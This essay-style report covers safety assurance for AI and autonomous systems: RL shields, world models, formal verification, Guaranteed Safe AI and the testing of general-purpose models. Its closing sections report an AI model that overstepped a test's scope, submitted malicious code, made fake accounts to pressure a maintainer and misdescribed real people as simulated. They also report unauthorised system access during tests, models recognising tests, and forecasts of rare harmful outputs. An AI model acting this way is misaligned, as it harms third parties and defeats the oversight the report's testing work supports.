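Krasowski and colleagues tested a shield of this kind on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German highways. They removed one vehicle from each scene and trained an agent to reach that vehicle's final position. The shield blocked any lane change whose path overlapped with positions other cars could occupy. If no action was safe, it switched to a cruise control that keeps a safe distance. Agents with the shield had no collisions in training or testing. In a preliminary comparison without the shield, the best of three learning algorithms reached the goal in 93.5% of test scenes, and the rest ended in a collision or ran out of time. Each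 scene lasted only about 12.5 seconds and the other cars presumably followed their recorded paths, so the result shows that the shield works as designed but gives little evidence of how it would perform in live traffic.

Most shields need the probabilities of dangerous events in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn these probabilities from samples, and only for events relevant to the safety specification. Their shield then protects against the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

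Suppose an action has caused no harm in ten trials. A shield that uses the observed frequency will assign it a risk of zero and allow it. But if the true risk is 5%, ten trials will all be harmless 60% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to 31%, so a robust shield will usually block the action. After 20,000 harmless trials, the interval extends only to about 0.02%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared a robust shield with one based on observed frequencies in variants of three simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shield met the required probability of safety wherever it could operate. The frequency-based shield tended to earn high rewards but often fell short of the safety requirement with small and moderate samples. In one version of Pacman, no robust shield existed when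 there were too few samples, because no behaviour was safe enough under the worst probabilities. With more data, the robust shield's rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, too few to measure a small risk, so the guarantee is supported mainly by the proof.

The proof needs one further assumption, because no number of harmless trials can show that harm is impossible. Engineers must either list the events that can occur or assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability.

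Shields can also check the output of language models. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) gives a language model a written description of the traffic and asks for a ranked list of driving actions. Software translates each action into logic, adds traffic rules, and computes whether the car could carry out the action without entering space that other road users might occupy. The car takes the first action that passes. If none does, or if the model fails to answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe plan. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which would apply the same basic idea to far more capable systems.

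Lin and colleagues stress that their guarantee depends on accurate predictions of other road users. It also depends on whether each approximation errs towards caution or optimism. Overestimating where other cars could be is cautious, but overestimating where the robotaxi could safely go is optimistic. Their check accepts an action if an overestimated set of the robotaxi's safe positions is never empty. This doesn't prove that a safe path exists, so a planner still has to find one.

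### Accuracy only where decisions depend on it

Designers can also simplify a model by making it accurate only where errors would change a decision. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly describes the goal of a world model as simulating the possibilities an agent can act on, without reproducing the world exhaustively. Ordinary training reduces a model's average prediction error, whereas decision-focused training reduces the loss from the actions a planner chooses using those predictions.

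With the costs given earlier for passing the queue, the robotaxi should slow down once the chance that a car pulls out exceeds 1.25%. If a model outputs 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the robotaxi still correctly keeps its speed. An output of 1% when the true chance is 1.5% is much closer, but the robotaxi then fails to slow down when it should. Decision-focused training would correct the second error but not the first.

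In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are close to optimal in both, in every state and for every goal of interest. An agent can ignore the difference between such environments. They also prove that if two environments require clearly different actions at a point that any good policy is likely to reach, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. For example, a dry road and one with black ice can look identical to a camera, so a self-driving car whose wheels have just slipped must keep that information in memory.

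Two models of the environment can lead to the same decisions but imply different levels of risk. Suppose a car's best choice is full speed whether the chance that another car pulls out is 0.1% or 1%. Collisions are ten times as frequent at 1%, but a model trained only to support good choices might not distinguish the two probabilities, so engineers could not use it to estimate risk. A policy that is close to optimal on average can also carry a risk of rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average loss, which is below any practical tolerance.

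A factor's relevance to reward also depends on how designers weight harm. The agent in Krasowski and colleagues' experiment gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for a crash. On those two terms alone, an attempt with a 51% chance of success and a 49% chance of a crash has a higher expected reward than giving up. Larger penalties help but are not always enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which agents without a shield were generally less safe despite a strong penalty, because more frequent positive rewards outweighed it. Keeping two models therefore seems wiser, as in the tank example, where the learner models energy use and the shield models only the water level.

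### What a robust agent has to learn

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. Regret is the gap between the agent's average utility and the best achievable average. A causal model describes which factors influence which others, and therefore what would happen if something changed one of them. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and an optimal agent's model is exact. They also show that such a model is enough to find low-regret actions under these shifts.

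The proof recovers the model by observing where the agent's choices change. Suppose an observer doesn't know the probability $p$ that a car pulls out, but can watch how an optimal robotaxi responds to known changes. An experimenter makes a car pull out on a share $q$ of passes and leaves the rest alone, so the total probability is

$$q + (1-q)\,p.$$

The robotaxi starts to slow down when this total reaches 1.25%. If that happens at $q = 0.754\%$, the observer can work out that $p$ is 0.5%. Richens and Everitt apply this idea to every factor that influences the utility, including factors the agent can't observe.

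The theorem implies that an agent that must do well under all these shifts can safely leave out only factors with no influence on utility. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts, so it doesn't apply to a robotaxi, whose braking slows the car behind. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do affect the environment. The shifts must also be changes in factors that already exist in the environment, so if loose cargo is a new factor, the theorem doesn't cover it.

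Even within the theorem's scope, an agent can also ignore some factors without any regret. Richens and Everitt mention one that changes only how widely an outcome varies, in a case where the average utility stays the same. Wider variation may well mean more accidents.

The theorem also assumes that the best action depends on the environment. If the only goal is to avoid collisions and the robotaxi is allowed to stay parked, staying parked is best in every environment, and the robotaxi needs no model of other drivers. The theorem is therefore about competence, and safety requires a rich model only to the extent that the system must also be useful or, like an aircraft in flight, has no action that is always safe.

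Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to $n$ successive steps, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ of each transition in the environment, to within

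$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, such as making an event happen at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in a series of attempts. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its choice gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step, since even an optimal one can make all its choices without learning these probabilities.

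The bound is weakest, relative to their probability, for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For an event with a probability of 0.001, an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ may be wrong by up to 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so it could treat the event as impossible. Reducing the possible error to 0.001 would require goals of about 2,200 steps.

Later work removed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that an agent with low average regret must also keep a memory of what it can't currently observe. But the 2025 theorem and Cifuentes's extension still assume that every state is reachable from every other, so neither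 covers environments where irreversible harm, such as a fatal crash, is possible.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

All these methods require somebody to decide what a model can leave out, which already takes knowledge of the environment. To prove that an abstraction is sound, engineers have to compare it with a fuller description, which has gaps of its own. The tank's abstraction leaves out temperature, which seems reasonable unless one knows that the inlet pipe runs outdoors. A hard frost can freeze the pipe, so that nothing flows in even when the valve is open, and the tank runs dry.

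Hazard analysis narrows the search by starting from the harm and working backwards. The tank can run dry only if more water flows out than in, so analysts ask what could reduce the inflow or increase the outflow. Their list of causes is much shorter than a list of everything in the environment, and it has a good chance of including "frozen pipe". Uber would probably have considered people who cross away from crosswalks if it had started from "the car hits a pedestrian". However, hazard analysis finds only the causes that somebody thinks of.

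Incident data can reveal causes that nobody thought of, but only after something has gone wrong. It also doesn't establish how far to generalise from each incident, as Waymo's repeated incidents in closed freeway lanes showed.

Monitoring can avoid the need to list causes. A frozen pipe, a leak and an extra tap all make the level fall while the valve is open. The tank's abstraction doesn't allow that, so a level sensor can reveal the modelling error whatever its cause. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield already tracks whether events fit the abstraction, but its guarantee ends when they don't, and designers have to add a response. For a robotaxi, the equivalent is a model that records which space is occupied and how fast that could change, without identifying what occupies it. Such a model covers the mattress, as long as the sensors detect it and the limits on its movement are right.

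This seems to be the best reply, but it works only if the system has enough time and a useful action to take. If the pipe freezes when the tank is down to 4 litres, users can empty it in four seconds, and the shield can only open a valve that is already open. With 60 litres in reserve, somebody would have a minute to turn off the taps.

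## What does a proof of safety show if the environment model is wrong?

The shield for the hot-water tank comes with a proof that the tank never runs dry. The proof is valid, but it covers only environments in which water flows in whenever the valve is open. If the inlet pipe froze, the tank would still run dry.

Every formal guarantee is conditional in this way. Let $A$ be the set of environment behaviours that the engineers assume are possible, $S$ the system and $\Phi$ the safety specification. The theorem is then

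$$\forall e \in A:\; (S, e) \models \Phi,$$

which means that the system meets its specification in every behaviour $e$ that belongs to $A$. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, can establish that this theorem is true. Whether the real environment stays inside $A$ is a question about roads or water pipes, and the checker has no information about those.

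Suppose engineers prove that the robotaxi always stops before it reaches a stationary object. They assume that it drives at 20 m/s or less, detects stationary objects at least 40 metres away, responds within half a second and can brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, it covers 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, which leaves 5 metres to spare. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop and hits the object at 12.6 m/s. The proof is still valid because it assumes braking at 8 m/s², so rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem.

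The spare 5 metres would still be enough if the car could brake at 6.7 m/s² or more. Engineers can learn a lot by working out in this way how wrong each assumption could be before the conclusion fails.

Contradictory assumptions are worse than false ones. If, because of a typing error, the assumptions require the car ahead to brake at less than 8 m/s² and also at more than 10 m/s², no behaviour satisfies both. The set $A$ is then empty, so the theorem is true of every system, including a car with no brakes. Engineers can catch this mistake by checking that at least one recorded drive satisfies all the assumptions.

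### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for false assumptions in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several computers and whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

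Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. In one case, Chapar's model of the network left out duplicate packets, which real networks sometimes deliver. Because the false assumptions were mostly about a small part of the surrounding software, Fonseca and colleagues could build a testing toolkit for that part. It automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

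The proofs did rule out the errors they covered, so the study supports verification as well as showing its limits. There is also evidence that verified software can withstand deliberate attack. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that project, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel held up under sustained attack by testers on real machines, one of which was a manned helicopter.

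Attackers can still break into a verified system by exploiting behaviour that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have done this through physical properties of the hardware, and cite work on rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. In an ordinary model of a computer, a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, so a proof that uses this model doesn't cover the attack.

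### Guaranteed Safe AI

Software runs in an environment that people designed. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems that affect the physical world, including systems far more capable than a robotaxi. They call their proposal Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
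- A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a certificate that others can check.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the guarantee comes from the check. The certificate can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing perfect safety. Ideally, public deliberation should determine what limit is acceptable.

The proposal is partly a response to the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair as an argument for theory, though a river doesn't respond to a bridge's design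 in the way that users respond to an AI system's safeguards.

Their definition requires the world model to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should be a conservative over-approximation. This is much the hardest requirement to meet. They rank ways of building the model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | A possible version for the robotaxi |
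|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the software | A network trained on recorded driving |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | A video model that predicts traffic |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models they have written | A program that proposes theories of why drivers change lanes |
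| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for braking and lane changes that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | Braking limits derived from the physics of rubber and tarmac |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The software never commands full throttle and full braking at once" |

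Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but Level 0 relies on hidden assumptions, while a Level 5 guarantee requires none about the environment. A Level 5 guarantee is very strong, but it can cover only how the software's outputs relate to its inputs. "No collisions" can't be a Level 5 specification, because a collision depends on where other objects are.

Designers can mix levels, for example by using a stricter model for the sensors than for pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at Level 4 or 5 and mention self-driving cars among the existing uses. Level 3 seems a better description of the self-driving case, because although the formula for a safe following distance is hand-written, companies choose the braking limits it uses.

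### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that no sufficiently accurate model of the world is possible. One of their answers is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

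$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the robotaxi takes ten steps a second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps and the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is 96.5%. To reach aviation's target of one failure per billion hours, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion. The true risk is probably much lower than the formula suggests, since most modelling errors are harmless. But to claim a lower risk, engineers have to show which errors are harmless, which is a further claim about the environment. An estimate of $\varepsilon$ from past driving includes only the kinds of error that past driving revealed.

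They would also monitor the system in use and hand control to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass the verifier again or move to a safe state. Each proof then covers a shorter period, but sixty one-minute approvals carry the same total risk as a single one-hour approval unless each renewal uses fresh measurements. Monitoring also helps little against slow harms, such as side effects that appear ten years after taking a medicine.

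They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because in many of the most worrying scenarios where AI escapes human control, the system carries out complicated plans very reliably. Such an AI must be able to predict the world well.

This doesn't follow, because a plan needs accurate predictions only for the course of events it relies on, while a proof has to cover everything that could happen. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no human could audit. And many accidents require no accurate model. Waymo's cars, for example, did not need an accurate model of roadworks to drive into closed lanes.

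The best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can dispute "no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s²" more easily than an assumption encoded in a billion network weights. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure a system's safety, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

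That is probably right if "ensure" means something close to certainty. But a road test can include things nobody thought of, such as mattresses on the road, although it assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test. A proof doesn't need that assumption, but it covers only what the model allows. A company that relied on proofs alone would lose its main way of discovering unmodelled factors. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend combining several approaches.

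### Biology, human behaviour and physical detail

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, whereas the threats that worry people most are physical. Dickson considers physical processes such as those in the human body far too complex to model in the necessary detail, and argues that even a perfect model would need data about the current state of the world that nobody could collect.

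Dalrymple and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and treating the remaining uncertainty conservatively.

One of their own examples is a good test of that remedy. They propose a verified system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. Proving that a machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list is feasible, and they rightly count it among the easier tasks. But that proof involves matching text and needs hardly any biology. To rule out every dangerous sequence, including new ones, the verifier would need a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, and no complete model exists.

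A conservative model would have to treat sequences with unknown effects as dangerous. This can preserve safety, but it would block a lot of legitimate research, since scientists often order new sequences to find out what they do. Any compromise would rely on biologists' judgement about which new sequences are harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They instead propose set-based prediction, which already works for traffic because cars have physical limits.

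An environment model that allows everything physically possible works less well for a chatbot, because physical limits don't narrow down what a reader might do with an answer. Someone who asks how to dilute bleach for cleaning could follow the instructions or drink the bleach. If the environment model allows every possible reaction, the verifier has to reject this answer and nearly every other useful one. Before the verifier can approve the answer, someone has to exclude some reactions as too unlikely or as the reader's own responsibility. A verifier can't prove that either exclusion is right, because the first is a distributional assumption about people and the second is a moral judgement.

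The objection about physical detail seems weaker, at least for machines. Engineers don't have to simulate the molecules in a tyre if they can measure how hard the car brakes. Dickson's point about collecting data is a serious problem for a Level 4 model, which starts from fundamental physics, but much less of one for a coarse model with a few measured limits. Some measurement is always necessary, though, because the laws of physics don't determine whether a particular tyre is worn.

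Proofs that hardware resists attack also depend on the physical model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to build systems from simple components, such as sensors and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal tampering. This could rule out attacks like rowhammer if the model includes interference between memory rows. But the proof covers only the chip as designed, so somebody still has to inspect the chip installed in a car, or trust the factory, to know that it matches the design.

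### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: building tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; training specialised AI systems to use those tools; and demonstrating the results in physical settings. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) described nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for the third part.

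General-purpose models then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that these models would probably soon have the necessary skills without special training. ARIA cancelled the second part shortly before applications closed and moved that part's £18 million to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but existing projects will run to completion.

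Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. The revised plan of May 2026 also scales back the programme's goal of building a political consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", because Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, from code on Android phones to systems that contain AI agents.

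ARIA says it made the change because cyberattacks are a growing threat and software provides quicker feedback. Both are good reasons, but software is also where the environment is easiest to specify, so the programme will probably test its proof tools much more thoroughly than it tests models of the physical world. ARIA still funds theorists who are developing ways to represent uncertainty and over-approximate real systems, and Ammann plans to return to physical applications as the tools mature.

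### Cheaper proofs and the cost of checking assumptions

Proving properties of software now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, the proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years.

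The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that no input below a size limit could cause a crash, though in some cases it first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes. More than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs are smaller than that, so testing could never cover them all.

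Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each of the 239 tests. Nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks. The checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely, but it accepts the assumptions it is given, so it doesn't protect against false ones.

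The library proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system. They don't directly cover the different machine code compiled for other processors, such as x86, which many computers use. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof applies to the machine code itself, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

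Progress can be rapid here partly because people designed the processors and wrote down what each instruction should do. There is no comparable specification of how cyclists behave or how wet roads affect a car. Suppose the robotaxi's camera software uses one of the verified libraries to decode images. Within its limits, the proof would rule out a software crash caused by a malformed file, which is a real benefit. But if mud covers the lens, the library will correctly decode an image that doesn't show the road.

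Even in software, the difficult work is shifting to the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification, the model and the choice of what to assume. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Ammann reaches it too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but still doesn't feel confident that a system is correct just because someone says they have verified it.

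AI can also make assumptions faster to find. Engineers can use a language model to search thousands of accident reports for conditions they forgot, and ARIA's tools are meant to help people notice hidden assumptions. Confirming an assumption about the physical world is slower. If proofs were quick to produce, engineers could redo the robotaxi's stopping proof for every braking limit from 2 to 10 m/s² in an afternoon, but they would have to measure the cars' braking on cold, wet roads to find out which of those limits the fleet's tyres can meet in winter.

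## Do tests of general-purpose AI models predict their behaviour in use?

A robotaxi company can exclude snow from its operational design domain (ODD) and keep its cars parked when it snows. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or GPT, has no comparable list of conditions. The same model may explain a lease, suggest a dose of medicine and edit a water company's control software. Users choose the task, tools and setting, and the developer learns of these choices only afterwards, if at all.

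Developers forbid some uses and block some requests, which amounts to a partial operational design domain. A company that builds a narrow product on the model, such as a chatbot that only handles train refunds, can write a much fuller one. But few conditions are ruled out for the general-purpose model, and its uses change after release. Customers connect new tools, people share ways to get round safeguards, and a model that turns out to be good at bookkeeping gets access to bank accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform, but a survey like this can go out of date with the next release.

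### What a pre-release test assumes

Pre-release tests can predict a model's behaviour in use only if their prompts resemble the ones users will write. Small differences can matter. For example, AISI found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model's answer is.

The test also has to last long enough. Many tests consist of one question and one answer, but an agent may work for hours and continue from summaries of its own earlier work. AISI reports that raising a test's compute limit changes agents' measured capability. A short test can therefore miss harmful actions that an agent would take only after many failed attempts.

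A model without tools such as internet access can describe a harmful action but can't carry it out, so a developer that tests it this way learns little about what it will do with tools.

Even a test that matches use in all these respects can be too small to detect rare failures. If a model has no failures in 10,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

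### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurs. Their method relies on the randomness in a model's output. The same query may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. They call a query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. If testers sample only one answer per query, a query with a probability of one in 1,000 will usually look as safe as one with a probability of one in a billion, but measuring $p$ distinguishes them. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can compute $p$ from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

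Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share that score above $\psi$ is roughly a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ then gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds:

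$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper's version has the opposite sign on $b$, which contradicts the line above it and is presumably a slip.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor, which is less than one. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries this factor is one half:

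| Most dangerous query in every | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | measured |
| 1,000 | one in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 3% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | forecast |

If the testers had sampled one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have had about a 1 in 750 chance of seeing a failure. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 3 in 4.

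Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the scores.

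The researchers also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

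These results are useful, but the largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating a thousand times further. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, and it may, but the line is fitted to just ten queries. If one user in a million discovers a new kind of trick, those ten queries will probably include no example of it. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so it corrects for the size of a test but not for distribution shift.

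### Tests built from real use

Developers can make test queries realistic by taking them from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or from a small trial release. This avoids having to guess what people will ask, and it gives common requests roughly their true weight.

Records of past usage come from people who were using an earlier model. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model, and that users may use a more capable model in new settings. A random sample of past conversations can also miss rare requests. If one conversation in a million involves a particular danger, a sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none.

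Agents are harder than chatbots to test on recorded interactions. To test a chatbot, researchers need only its next answer in the recorded conversation. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so once it departs from the recording, researchers need another source of responses. Driving simulators that replay recorded traffic have the same problem. AISI's researchers had to solve it when they turned the record of a real incident into a test.

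### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went outside the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

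In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July.

The simulated network was connected to the real internet, although the testers had assumed that a simulated target would keep the model's actions inside the simulation. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. A model that kept trying therefore had a reason to look elsewhere. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

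Mythos 5 also wrongly stated that the people it was targeting, whom it called "personas", were simulated parts of the test.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered that the search had missed some tests with internet access, and found the fourth incident among them. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

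### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether better information would have stopped the model from submitting the malicious code. They took the summary from which Mythos 5 would continue its work just before the submission, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions.

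After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The results are still strong evidence against using a model's answers about right and wrong to predict its actions in a long task, and they cast some doubt on the multiple-choice questions in the forecasting experiment.

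Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether models would attack people or projects outside the task they had been given. The models began with a summary of failed attempts.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
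| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Behaviour also depended on where the test started. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the new scenarios but often did in the replays, which began when the attack was nearly ready. A developer that ran only the new scenarios would have concluded that both models were close to safe in this respect.

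### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models now recognise tests, which can make the results a poor guide to their behaviour in use. A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it recognises that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it treats its surroundings as simulated, because then nobody seems to be at risk.

Measurements of test recognition differ widely, partly because they count different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's figure for an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, the testing report Anthropic published with the model. The highest figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026).

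| Model | What the testers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | It privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Mythos 5 | Its reasoning during the task raised the possibility of an alignment test | 2% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Mythos 5 | It identified an alignment test when asked about the purpose | 45% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
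| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of test awareness were linked to a choice it made | 43% | cheema |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | It considered that it might be in an alignment test | 96% | AISI |

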